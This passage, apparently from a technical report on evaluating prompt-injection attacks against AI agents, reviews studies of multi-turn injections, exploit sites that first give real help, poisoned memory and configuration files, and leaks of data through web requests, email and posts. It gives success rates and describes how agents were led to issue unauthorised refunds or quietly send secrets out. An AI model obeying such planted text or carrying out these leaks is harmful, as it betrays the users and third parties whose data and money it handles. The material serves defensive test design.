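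As with repeated attempts, the 87% holds only if the tasks are independent. If the planted text is on one supplier's website, a user who never deals with that supplier faces no risk from it, while a user who checks the site every day faces much more risk than average.

A designer comparing how well two models resist injections should make sure both encounter the injection, because one may seldom open the file that contains it, as Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom opened README files. To test a defence that works by keeping the agent away from risky content, the designer has to start the runs from the user's request instead of guaranteeing exposure.

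A forecast needs to account for how often the agent meets the injection and how often the attack succeeds when it does. Measuring these separately can avoid the need for one expensive test. The designer can place a harmless marker phrase on each surface, run many ordinary tasks and count how often the marker enters the agent's context. A smaller set of runs with guaranteed exposure can then measure how often the attack succeeds for each kind of task. If the agent finds content by searching, the marker has to be in text that ranks as well as the attacker's would. If the agent saves text to memory, the count also has to include later sessions that retrieve the marker.

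## Testing injections that act later or over several turns

Most of the tests described so far end soon after the agent reads the injected text. If the agent hasn't achieved the attacker's goal by then, the attack counts as a failure. But injected text can still influence an agent after a later user request or in a later session. A session is one continuous conversation, and the agent normally starts the next one with a fresh context.

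An injection can act at four different times, and each requires the test to simulate something different.

| Timing | Example | What the test has to simulate |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, immediate action | An email asks the agent to forward a file, and the agent forwards it | A tool reply with the injected text, and the agent's next few actions |
| Several exposures within a task | A web page sends the agent to an email, which makes a harmful action look necessary | Every text the attacker plants, the order in which the agent reads them, and whether the attacker can revise later ones during the run |
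| A wait for a later user action | A document describes a false refund routine, and the user later asks for refunds | Further requests in the same session, including any shortening of the context between them |
| Storage for a later session | A web page gets the agent to save a false preference, which the agent follows weeks later | The agent's decision to save the text, a new session without the original page, the retrieval of the saved text and a later task |

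### Several exposures within a task

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that unfold over many turns, using 644 cases in 28 simulated environments. The user is the attacker in two of its five attack types. In the other three, the attacker inserts text into content the agent reads.

One of those three, task injection, breaks the attacker's goal into separate tool calls and invents steps that connect them to the user's task. In one example, the user asks the agent to read a web page. The page directs the agent to an inbox for missing information, and an email there directs it to the attacker's site. The site then presents changing the members of the user's Slack team as the way to fix an error.

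The researchers compared this attack with AgentDojo's stock text, which the attacker plants once.

| Model | One stock text | Task injection over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Besides the number of turns, the two attacks differ in that a language model writes the task injections and revises them in response to the agent's actions, while the stock text is fixed. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues varied the maximum number of attack turns. GPT-4o's rate rose to about 80% with five turns, and Qwen-3's reached about 90% with three. Allowing more rounds of revision had a smaller effect, so the number of turns probably has an effect of its own, at least for these two models.

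The attacker also needs to see what the agent does during the run. A site owner or tool provider can see some of this, because the agent's requests reach their servers. Someone who has posted a review or sent an email usually can't, so a test that models this kind of attacker should finalize all the planted texts before the run starts.

Another attack, objective drifting, uses a series of small nudges. The user might tell a shopping agent to look for low prices, while product descriptions and search results repeatedly promote a brand. The attack succeeded in 73.7% of cases against GPT-5.1, 15.8% against Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1 had looked almost immune to the single stock text. But buying the wrong product is a milder goal than most attacks have, so the difference can't be attributed to timing alone.

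### Do longer tasks make attacks more successful?

The published findings conflict, partly because "long-horizon" can describe either the attack or the user's task. In AgentLAB, giving the attacker more turns raised the success rate. In the coding tests by Guo, Liu and colleagues, the attacker planted one text, and the success rate against GPT-5.4 fell by more than half when the user's task became longer.

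INFUSE found that more steps went with more successful attacks. This suggests the opposite, but the evidence is weak because the link did not hold within individual models.

The results from AgentLAB and the coding tests may both be correct. A longer task surrounds a single planted text with more legitimate work, but it also gives an attacker who can write in several places more chances to steer the agent. To measure the effect of task length, a designer should therefore keep the number of planted texts the same.

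### Sites that help before they exploit

*The Long Con on the Web* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies a site owner who gives a coding agent real help before asking for something harmful. The agent searches the web for guidance on a business task and finds the site owner's guide. Its first five steps are correct, and the agent can check each one on the user's system. The last page then presents a harmful action as a required step.

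In one scenario, a site helps the agent connect an ordering system to a message service, and the connection works. The site then tells the agent to install an additional rule package that lets the attacker run code in the ordering system.

The researchers combined eight kinds of business task with seven kinds of harm, such as leaking data and deleting records, to make 56 scenarios. Each task could be completed without the harmful action. The agents worked with simulated company systems and a local search service, and an attack counted as successful only if the company's server recorded the harmful change. Each scenario allowed up to two attempts and counted as a success if either worked, so the success rate for a single attempt may be lower.

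The attack succeeded in 48 of the 56 scenarios (85.7%) against Codex with GPT-5.5, 38 (67.9%) against ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash and 34 (60.7%) against QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus. The best of the four single-page attacks used for comparison averaged 32.1% across the three agents.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of the earlier help by varying the number of helpful steps from zero to five on two of the agents. The attack's success rate rose from 25.0% to 85.7% on Codex and from 37.5% to 67.9% on ZCode. Adding the same help to one of the comparison attacks raised its success rate from 25.0% to 55.4% on ZCode, but only from 23.2% to 32.1% on Codex.

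The researchers call this trust-like behaviour and do not claim that agents trust a site as a person would. The agent may be following a procedure by then and treating the harmful action as the next step. A test designer could distinguish these explanations by having one site provide the help and an unrelated site give the harmful instruction.

Help was not enough by itself. When the researchers kept the help but removed the final page's references to official policy, the rate on Codex fell from 85.7% to 12.5%, below the 25.0% that the full wording achieved without help.

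To prepare the site, the attacker also has to know the company's workflow, the agent's likely search query and a real but optional feature of the company's system. The rates therefore apply to an attacker who has studied a particular kind of company, and a task-universal attacker would probably do worse.

A separate experiment tested whether an agent would find such pages on the public web. For legal and safety reasons, Xu and colleagues published only harmless help pages, one set for each scenario. ZCode, using Bing's search service, found the right page in 46 of the 56 scenarios (82.1%) and followed its guidance in 43 (76.8%). In the ten scenarios where it didn't find the page, similarly titled pages ranked higher.

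This experiment shows that an agent will find and use an unknown site's advice, which is a necessary step in the attack. The researchers conclude that the attack "remains effective on the public Web", but the experiment contained no harmful instruction, so it provides no attack success rate for the public web.

### Poisoned files in OpenClaw

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that persist between sessions. Their target was OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer with full access to it. They connected a working copy to Gmail, the computer's files and the payment service Stripe (in test mode).

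OpenClaw keeps several files between sessions, and its software loads them into the context at the start of each one. The agent can edit these files as it learns about its owner. The researchers ran the agent on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows the files attacked and the range of attack success rates across the four models.

| Group | Files | Contents | Attack success rate |
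|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MEMORY.md | Learned facts and the owner's preferences | 44.2% to 89.2% |
| Identity | SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md, AGENTS.md | The agent's persona and rules, and a profile of the owner | 33.1% to 85.4% |
| Capability | The skills folder | Instructions and scripts for particular jobs | 55.4% to 88.5% |

The knowledge rates also include cases in which the planted text stayed in the conversation and never entered a file.

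The study covered 12 harmful outcomes, such as issuing refunds or sending out a passport scan, and ran every case five times. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. Without poisoning, the agent took the harmful action in 10.0% to 36.7% of cases, depending on the model. Tests of delayed injections need this control because a risky later request can cause harm even when the stored files are clean.

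The researchers measured the attack in two phases. In the first, a message asks the agent to change one of its files, for instance by adding a false record that refunds are issued routinely. In the second, the user asks for "the usual refund pass" in a new session. The agent finds the false record in its memory and issues the refunds.

They also ran the second phase separately for the memory and identity files, with the poisoned text already in the file. This setup, called preloading, guarantees that the first phase has succeeded. For the identity files, the results let us compare the product of the two phases' success rates with the rate measured over the whole attack.

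| Model | Agent changes the file | Harmful action with a preloaded file | Product | Measured over the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.2% | 93.1% | 83.0% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.4% | 91.5% | 78.1% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 76.2% | 73.3% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4% | 60.8% | 39.8% | 33.1% |

Preloading shows how an agent behaves once the hostile text is in place. Claude Opus 4.6 resists changing its files, so without preloading it would be harder to measure how the model responds to files that someone has already changed. Preloading also suits attacks in which the agent never writes the file, such as when the user copies a stranger's configuration into a project.

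Preloading the text doesn't show whether the agent would have saved it, or in what form. For GPT-5.4, the product is about 10 points higher than the measured rate. This may be because the agent's saved version was less effective than the researchers' preloaded one, although the measured rate also varied considerably between runs.

A preloaded test also can't measure a defence that protects the file. One defence was an instruction to wait for the owner's approval before making lasting changes. With it, the agent made 5.0% of the malicious changes on average, down from 87.0%. But it also blocked at least 86% of the legitimate changes with every model, so it nearly stopped the agent from learning.

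Even in the complete two-phase runs, the researchers sent the first-phase requests to the agent as messages, whereas an outsider would have to place them in an email or web page that the agent reads while doing something else. The first-phase rates therefore show how readily the agent edits its files when asked directly, and an outsider would probably succeed less often. The tests of malicious skills leave out even more, because the study assumes that the owner has already installed the skill.

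Some skill attacks don't involve persuading the model either. Scripts hidden in skills succeeded in 77.1% to 100% of cases, mostly because the agent ran them without inspecting them. Hostile instructions in a skill's documentation succeeded in 75.0% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 3.3% with Claude Opus 4.6. The combined rate for skills is therefore a poor measure of how well the models resist injected text.

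In the same study, when the false information appeared earlier in the conversation and no file was changed, a later request in the same session led to harm in 76.7% to 83.3% of cases for three of the models and 40.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. These attacks work only while the planted text remains in the context, so a test with two short turns may overstate the risk for a product that shortens or summarises long conversations.

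### From reading a document to using a false memory

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls only something the assistant reads, such as a document or web page. The attacker tries to get the assistant to save a false memory about the user, for example that the user always wants backups sent to a certain address. The paper calls this sleeper memory poisoning because the memory has no effect until a later session.

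The attack has to pass three stages. The assistant must write the false memory, a later session must retrieve it, and the assistant must use it as the attacker intended. The end-to-end success rate is therefore

P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved).

To develop the attack, the researchers had one language model write reusable templates for the injected text and another explain why templates failed. The attacker could put any false memory into the finished template. The researchers tested writing false memories on 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details, and in the other 200 it concerned actions by an agent.

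Tests of the later stages used 400 of the memories, split equally between the two kinds. Half of the later tasks were related to the false memory and half were not. The action tasks ran in a simulated workspace modelled on OpenClaw.

The table shows the results for action memories with related tasks. The assistant wrote its own memories with a tool, and a second language model chose which ones to retrieve. The last column is the product of the published rates.

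| Model | Written | Retrieved | Used, if retrieved | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 67% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 4% |

Out of 100 attacks on Kimi-K2.6, about 81 would write a memory. A related later task would retrieve about 77 of those memories (0.95 × 81), and the assistant would act on about 63 (0.82 × 77). With unrelated tasks, the retrieval rate falls to 18% and the usage rate to 12%, so the assistant would act on the memory in just under 2% of attacks (0.81 × 0.18 × 0.12).

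These products are approximations. Pulipaka and colleagues also analysed the attack end to end, and for action memories with related tasks it succeeded 3.0% to 66.0% of the time, depending on the model. The 79% calculated for GPT-5.4 is therefore higher than any end-to-end rate they report.

One possible reason is that the researchers tested the later stages with memories they had directly told each model to save, rather than those the attack had produced. When a model refused to save the false information, they used another model's version. This gave every model the same number of later tests, but the wording may have been more effective than what a real attack would produce.

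Nearly all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's advantage comes from the writing stage. When it didn't save an action memory, it often told the user that the document contained a suspicious request, whereas most of the other models usually ignored the request silently. It was much less resistant to false preferences, beliefs and personal details, which it saved in 64.2% of cases. The other five models saved them in 88.6% to 99.8% of cases.

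The rates also depend on how the software presents documents and memories. GPT-5.5 saved false memories almost every time with a set-up modelled on ChatGPT, but less often with set-ups modelled on Claude and Gemini. The researchers also checked a sample of successful attacks by hand on the public web interfaces. The attacks worked in 24 of 25 cases each on ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi-K2.6. This shows that the problem exists in real products, but not how common it is, because the sample included only attacks that had already worked.

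### How the memory design changes the result

Some products use a separate program, a memory manager, to decide what to save. In this study, the manager received the user's question and the assistant's answer but not the document, so the attacker first had to get the false information into the answer. The rate at which action memories were written fell for every model, for example from 91.5% to 46.5% for GPT-5.5 and from 81.0% to 65.0% for Kimi-K2.6.

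The writing rate also depended on the manager. In a smaller test across all six assistants, it averaged 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most permissive of the five managers tested, so its rates may be higher than in products with a stricter manager.

Pulipaka and colleagues also compared three ways of retrieving memories. The table gives the share of false action memories that reached the context.

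| Retrieval design | Related task | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|
| All memories go into the context | 100%, by design | 100%, by design |
| A language model selects relevant memories | 94% to 98% | 13% to 18% |
| Embedding search returns the top 5 of 40 to 60 memories | 100% | 98% to 99% |

The embedding search nearly always returned the false memory, even for unrelated tasks. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between requests to an agent and memories about how an agent should work. The choice of harmless memories may have made the effect stronger, because they came from a collection of facts about users. In a store full of work instructions, more of the other memories would also resemble the requests.

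For Kimi-K2.6 with unrelated tasks, putting every memory into the context raises the product from just under 2% to about 10% (0.81 × 1 × 0.12). Describing the agent in a test report only as having memory therefore omits whether every memory enters the context, which can change the result fivefold.

### Tests that stop too early or start too late

A test that stops after one session can miss delayed harm. GPT-5.4 saved 97% of the false action memories, but a single-session test that checked only for the later harmful action would report an attack success rate of 0%. With little extra work, testers can compare the agent's memory and configuration files before and after each run and report any hostile change as a partial success for the attack.

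Resistance within one session also doesn't guarantee resistance later. In AgentLAB, task injection never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but memory attacks succeeded in 38.8% of cases. These attacks hide small false preferences in emails, code comments and product descriptions, so that the saved memories make a later action seem acceptable. Chu's survey found no benchmark for attacks through stored memory, a gap that AgentLAB partly fills.

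A defence can also look more effective in a single-session test than in one that spans sessions. In AgentLAB, a classifier that searches tool replies for hostile instructions reduced the success rate of task injection against GPT-5.1 from 21.5% to 2.8%, but reduced that of memory poisoning only from 51.3% to 38.5%. The two attacks also had different goals, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

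A test that starts too late can overstate the risk, because it skips steps at which real attacks fail. If a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 began with the false action memory already saved, the attack would succeed in about 56% of related tasks (0.94 × 0.60), compared with about 4% when the assistant has to save the memory first. Starting late can also change which model looks safest. Gemini 3.1 Pro used false memories more often than GPT-5.4 did but saved fewer of them, so multiplying the rates for each step gives Gemini the lower overall attack success rate.

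The prefilled conversations in the red-teaming competition also skip steps, since they start after the agent has opened the hostile content. Skipping steps is reasonable for a worst-case test. It is also useful for testing a defence that acts on saved memories, because a better attack may later get the agent to save a malicious one.

A designer with a limited budget can test each stage separately on many cases and run the complete attack on a smaller sample. In the complete runs, later stages should use the exact text the agent saved earlier. If the success rate of the complete runs differs clearly from the product of the separate stages' success rates, the designer should base any forecast on the complete runs.

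A forecast also has to account for repeated use, because the assistant needs to save a false memory only once and many later sessions can retrieve it. Let w be the chance of writing the memory, r the chance that one later session retrieves it and u the chance that the assistant then uses it. If the later sessions are independent, the chance of at least one success in n of them is

w × [1 − (1 − r × u)ⁿ].

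For Kimi-K2.6 with 50 unrelated tasks, this gives 0.81 × [1 − (1 − 0.18 × 0.12)⁵⁰], or about 54%, compared with under 2% for one such task. The result can't exceed 81%, because later sessions can't retrieve a memory that the assistant didn't save.

In practice, the sessions won't be fully independent, and the user may notice the false memory and delete it. The sleeper memory study tests each memory in a single later session, so it doesn't simulate this. A designer can get closer to real use by running several sessions in a row, letting the agent update its memory normally, and recording how long the false entry lasts.

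## Choosing the attacker's goal and the way data leaves

How serious a success rate is depends on the attacker's goal. If one attack makes an agent print a harmless phrase and another makes it send out customer records, both may succeed in 20% of runs, but only the second causes a loss. The README tests by Guo, Liu and colleagues showed that the goal also changes the rate.

### Four checks for a goal

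A designer can check four things before adopting a goal:

- A real attacker would gain something from it.
- The deployed agent has the permissions it requires.
- The test environment can carry it out.
- A program can verify the result.

The table applies these checks to four common goals.

| Goal | Does the attacker gain? | Does the agent have permission? | Can the environment carry it out? | Can a program verify it? |
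|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print a set phrase | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes, by searching the reply |
| Call an unrelated tool | Depends on what the tool does | Only if the deployed agent has that tool | Only if the tool has a real effect in the test | Yes, from the log, though a call doesn't prove harm |
| Send money | Yes, if the attacker can use the receiving account | Only if the agent can pay, and only up to its limit | Needs simulated accounts | Yes, from the record of payments |
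| Leak a file | Yes, if the contents are worth having | Needs access to the file and a way to send it | Needs the file, an open channel and a place to collect the data | Yes, by putting a unique marker in the file and searching for it where the data arrives |

Making the agent output a set phrase can still be a sensible goal if the phrase itself does damage, such as a false figure in a report that managers act on. An unrelated tool call is harder to interpret because the tool may be harmless, as some in Agent Security Bench are.

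A simple way to test permissions and feasibility is to ask the agent for the attacker's goal directly, as if the user wanted it. If the agent can't carry out that request, a 0% attack success rate isn't evidence of resistance. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar check for the agent tasks in its benchmark, NTBench, telling a model to follow each injected instruction and discarding those it couldn't carry out. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed before each run that the goal was unmet, so that a setting that already had the attacker's preferred value couldn't count as a success.

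### How stolen data reaches the attacker

Leaking a file takes more steps than the other goals in the table. The agent has to get access to the secret and send it through an exfiltration channel, and the attacker has to be able to collect it at the other end. The chance of a leak is therefore

P(access) × P(sent, if accessed) × P(collected, if sent).

Suppose a hostile email leads an agent to open a confidential contract in 60% of runs. The agent tries to send the contract out in 50% of those runs, but a filter on outgoing mail stops 90% of the attempts. The contract then reaches the attacker in 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 3% of runs. The leak rate would be 50% in a test that puts the contract in the context from the start and has no filter.

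Web requests are the least conspicuous channel because they can look like ordinary browsing to the agent. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the agent builds a web address with the stolen data in its query string, the part that carries values to the server. Fetching the address delivers the data, and the server's access log records it.

The next table compares the four main channels. The last column lists controls that a deployed agent may have, which vary by product.

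| Channel | What the attacker needs to collect the data | What a deployed agent may block or put to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Web request | A server that logs requests | Block addresses outside an approved list, or ask before opening a new site |
| Email | An inbox | Block outside recipients, or show the draft before sending |
| Public post | The ability to read the page | Ask before posting |
| Form entry | Control of the page or of a script on it | Refuse to fill in passwords and card numbers, or ask the user to do it |

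If the agent leaks data in a public post on a site it normally uses, a list of approved sites won't block the post, and the attacker needs no server. But the user, the site's moderators and everyone else can also read the post. Leaking data through a form requires much more access, so the LoginTrap attacker had to run a login page.

Asking the user for approval is more practical for emails and posts than for web requests, because a browsing agent makes so many web requests. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) argue that requiring approval for every request would remove much of the benefit of having an agent, and that users often can't tell whether a request described as a connection check is legitimate.

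Confirmation can still make a large difference where it is practical, as it did in the earlier tests of OpenAI's Operator, although those attacks had a mix of goals and don't isolate data theft. If the deployed agent has such barriers, a test that leaves them out will overstate the attack success rate. A designer who can't predict how users will respond can run the test with and without the barriers and report the two rates as a range.

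### Leaks that the final answer doesn't show

In February 2026, Lan and colleagues tested an agent that automatically fetches a preview of any web address in the conversation. The user asked it to summarize a page where the attacker had put instructions to send a secret from the agent's context to the attacker's server. The instructions were in the page's title, description, body or link text.

The researchers combined these four placements with two ways of reaching the page (directly or through redirects) and two ways of sending the secret (whole or in four pieces). They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs, all on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 88.1% of these runs. When the agent reached the page directly and the attacker wanted the secret sent whole, the rate was 96.7% to 100%, depending on the placement.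 In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer to the user looked harmless. A test that checked only the answer would have measured a success rate of about 4% instead of 88%. To catch such leaks, a designer has to record the data sent through every channel the agent can use, including the simulated mailbox and any public pages.

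An agent can contact the attacker's server without delivering the secret. When the attacker wanted the secret whole, the first request carried sensitive data in 96.7% of runs on average. The agent still contacted the server in about 77% of runs when asked to send the secret in pieces, but the first request carried recognisable data in only 26.3%. The paper reports 15.8% for the first three requests combined, which by its own definition can't be lower than the figure for the first request alone, so the results for split secrets are unreliable.

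The near-certain leakage rate doesn't generalise far. The secret was already in the context, the system prompt contained little more than the format for tool calls, and nothing blocked outgoing requests. The test therefore guaranteed that the model had the secret and could send it out, and measured only whether one small model would obey the injection. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up favours the attacker, but argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they use tools more reliably and follow instructions better. Several recent models resist simple injections well in other tests, so this claim needs to be tested. The lesson for detection is more general, because any agent that can make requests while it writes an answer could leak data without mentioning it.

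Lan and colleagues also tested defences on the body placement, with 30 runs each. A system prompt that told the model never to follow instructions from web content lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 66.7%. Marking the page as untrusted data had no effect on its own. The agent attempted a leak in every run with a list of approved domains, but the list stopped them all because the software checked the address after the model had written the request.

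That list contained three company addresses and one example domain, so an agent that has to browse the open web couldn't work with it. An attacker may get around even a longer list through a compromised page or a redirect on an approved site. Another filter also stopped every leak by blocking addresses that contained suspicious words, but one of those words appears in the paper's own example of the attacker's address, and a real attacker would choose a different address.

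### Clicking a pop-up and completing the attack

Some tests stop before any harm occurs. The 2024 pop-up study by Zhang, Yu and Yang counted a click on the pop-up as a successful attack. WASP reported separately how often agents were diverted and how often they completed the attacker's goal. Huang and colleagues (October 2026) also measured both stages, using nine simulated websites modelled on services such as GitHub, Slack and Walmart.

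The pop-up contained a button or link, often presented as a required check. Clicking it took the agent to another page with more text planted to make it finish the attacker's goal, such as sending a message, changing account settings or making a purchase. Code checked whether the unauthorised change was in place when the run ended.

Across eight models, agents engaged with the pop-up in 52.4% of runs, but the attacker achieved the goal in only 17.1%. It would be wrong to divide the second figure by the first to get a completion rate, because some attacks in the study succeeded without the agent clicking the planted button or link. The gap also varied by model:

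| Model | Engaged with the pop-up | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 42.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 69.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Goal length may explain part of the gap. Huang and colleagues estimate that about a third of the 326 goals need at least ten actions, which gives the agent many chances to return to the user's task or get lost. About another third of the goals only require browsing or ending on a particular page, and it is less clear what an attacker would gain from those.

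The study's overall success rate of 20.4% also needs careful interpretation because it includes direct injections, which add text to the user's own request. These account for nearly all the successes against GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The agents couldn't leave the task's website, so the test provides no evidence about leaks through requests to an attacker's server.

Checking only the end of a run can also miss harm. An agent might post a password publicly and then delete the post, but the attacker may already have copied it. Huang and colleagues recorded goals that the agent achieved and later reversed, but didn't count them as successes. That rule suits a changed account setting, but a test for leaks should count a success as soon as the data reaches a place where the attacker can collect it.

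### Goals that alter the user's own task

Most benchmarks give the attacker a goal unrelated to the user's task, such as emailing a stranger when the user wants a guest list. Two benchmarks from late 2026 instead use goals that change the result of the user's task.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) calls this task tampering. In one of its 90 cases, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence contains a false reason to pay $1,074.99. The agent would issue a refund anyway, so the attacker only has to change the amount. This goal passes the four checks easily, because the buyer receives the extra money and a program can read the amount in the tool call.

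The researchers wrote up to six kinds of planted text for each case, all with the same harmful outcome, and tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5. The table describes each kind using the refund example. The percentages are averages over all cases and models. The filter, part of a defence called DRIFT, uses a language model to remove instructions that conflict with the user's request.

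| What the planted text does | No defence | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Asks outright for the larger refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Cites a false refund rule | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Warns of a false consequence of paying less | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Claims that the system can't process less | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| Misexplains what the recorded amount covers | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| States a false authorised total | 18.6% | 12.1% |

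The filter worked well against outright requests but much less well against false statements of fact. Testing only requests would therefore make the filter seem more protective than it is. The result also supports the earlier suspicion that filters for off-task instructions miss hostile text closely related to the user's task.

Progent, which restricts tool calls with rules generated from the user's request, helped even less, lowering the average attack success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%. The harmful call used a tool that the task needed, and the agent had to look up the correct amount during the run, so the rules rarely excluded the false amount. CaMeL lowered the rate to 1.3%, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of user tasks when there was no attack.

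In every test case, the user's request states which record or procedure decides the matter. The researchers analysed two models' runs in detail, and when these models explicitly resisted an attack, they cited that record or procedure about 99% of the time. Real users often leave this information out, so the measured attack success rates may understate the risk for vaguer requests. The rates may also overstate the risk, because each test pairs the planted text with a user task that depends on it, which a real attacker can't arrange.

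Gong and colleagues study what they call near-target attacks, which aim for an outcome that closely resembles the correct one. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants to set up a recurring payment of 50. The ordinary injected goal is to change the user's password, while the near-target goals are to schedule the payment for the wrong day or raise the amount to 51.

On AgentDojo, with three attempts per case, ordinary goals succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.3% of cases, goals that made the result incorrect in 32.4%, and goals the researchers classed as harmful in 5.7%. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 1.5%, 7.5% and 2.8%. All seven models followed this pattern. In a separate set of language tasks, such as answering questions about a document, the rates for Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to resist injections, were 3.2% for ordinary goals, 36.7% for goals that made the result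 incorrect, and 18.4% for harmful goals.

The goals are only part of the reason for these gaps. On the agent tasks, a near-target attack usually counted as successful if the agent made the specified tool call, while an ordinary attack had to change the state of the simulated environment. The model that wrote the near-target attacks also knew the user's request and the correct next step, which an outside attacker would rarely know. Many of the incorrect outcomes would also be of little use to an attacker. For example, few people would profit from making a payment arrive a day late. The harmful goals are closer to what a real attacker might want, and their advantage over ordinary goals on AgentDojo was much smaller.

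An attacker may be able to steer an agent without giving it instructions. Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Servitude*, planted fake reviews that accused competing travel businesses of safety failures and recommended the attacker's business. Agents chose that business for 60.4% of requests, compared with 66.0% when the planted text contained commands and 0.7% when there was no planted text. The fake reviews made up a quarter of those on the page, which is a lot for a well-known business but plausible for a small one.

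Whether a fake review counts as prompt injection depends on the definition. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues define an attack by whether the source has the authority to settle the decision, and treat a false claim from an authorised source as misinformation. A customer is a normal source for an account of their own visit, so a fake review may count as misinformation. A single success rate that combined such cases with injected commands would be hard to interpret, so a designer should report them separately.

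### Who is harmed

An attacker's goal may harm someone other than the user. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents StakeBench, a benchmark built on a simulated online shop. It sorts attackers' goals by whether they harm the user, a seller or the platform. A user might lose personal data or pay for an unwanted product, and a seller might suffer from false ratings or cancelled orders. Of the 264 cases, 156 use indirect injection through content such as reviews and product details.

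The researchers tested two browser agents, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A language model judged whether the attack succeeded and, separately, whether it disrupted the user's task. Averaged over the two models, the results for indirect injection were:

| Agent | Party harmed | Attack succeeded | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | User | 49.5% | 18.5% |
| NanoBrowser | Seller | 60.0% | 35.0% |
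| BrowserUse | User | 50.5% | 18.8% |
| BrowserUse | Seller | 56.7% | 38.7% |

Attacks on users succeeded in about half of the runs but disrupted the task in fewer than a fifth, so many victims would get what they asked for and have no obvious reason to suspect an attack. A test that treats a completed user task as evidence of safety would miss these attacks. Measuring harm only to the user would also miss harm to others, such as a seller who loses orders because of a false rating.

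Wang, Li and colleagues describe harm to the platform as a nearly universal by-product of the other attacks. This pattern comes largely from their labelling, because they decided in advance to assign at least one kind of platform harm to every indirect attack on a user or seller.

StakeBench also directly tests how the goal's closeness to the user's request affects the attack's success rate. When the attacker wanted the agent to buy a different product of the kind the user had asked for, the attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs with BrowserUse and 79.2% with NanoBrowser. When the product belonged to another category, the rates fell to 30.6% and 27.8%. When the goal didn't involve a purchase, they were 5.6% and 27.8%. The easiest of these goals may also do the least damage, since the user could still end up with an acceptable product. A high success rate for such a goal shouldn't be used as a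 measure of the risk of theft.

### Whether obeying a harmless instruction is a failure

If an agent follows an injected instruction to end its summary with the word "banana", the test has arguably found a failure, because the agent let an unauthorised source control its behaviour and the next instruction might be more harmful. Harmless goals are also safe to test on live accounts, and they may succeed often enough to show a difference between two placements when a damaging goal would almost never work.

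The argument against harmless goals is that a model may follow harmless requests precisely because they are harmless. The README results fit this explanation, since GPT-5.4 was about five times as likely to list the files as to copy the account file. Agents also have to follow some instructions in outside content to be useful, such as the set-up steps in a project the user wants to install, so whether following an instruction is a fault depends on what the user authorised.

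A low attack success rate on harmless goals isn't reassuring either, because a model can learn to ignore text that is obviously out of place and still accept a false detail that fits. For the language tasks, Gong and colleagues used ordinary goals such as beginning the answer with a fake error message or adding praise for a product. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 0.4% of cases, yet near-target attacks on the same tasks made its answer incorrect in 33.0% of cases and harmful in 13.9%.

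Obeying a harmless instruction is therefore evidence of a weakness, but how often the agent obeys doesn't measure damage. The designer should report this result as the rate at which the agent followed injected text, and not average it with rates of theft or unauthorised payments. To estimate damage, the designer can use a harmless goal to find the placements where the agent follows injected text, then test those placements in an isolated environment with a goal that passes all four checks. A few placements where the harmless goal failed are also worth testing, because a goal closer to the user's task may still work there.

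## Checking the assumptions against attacks outside the laboratory

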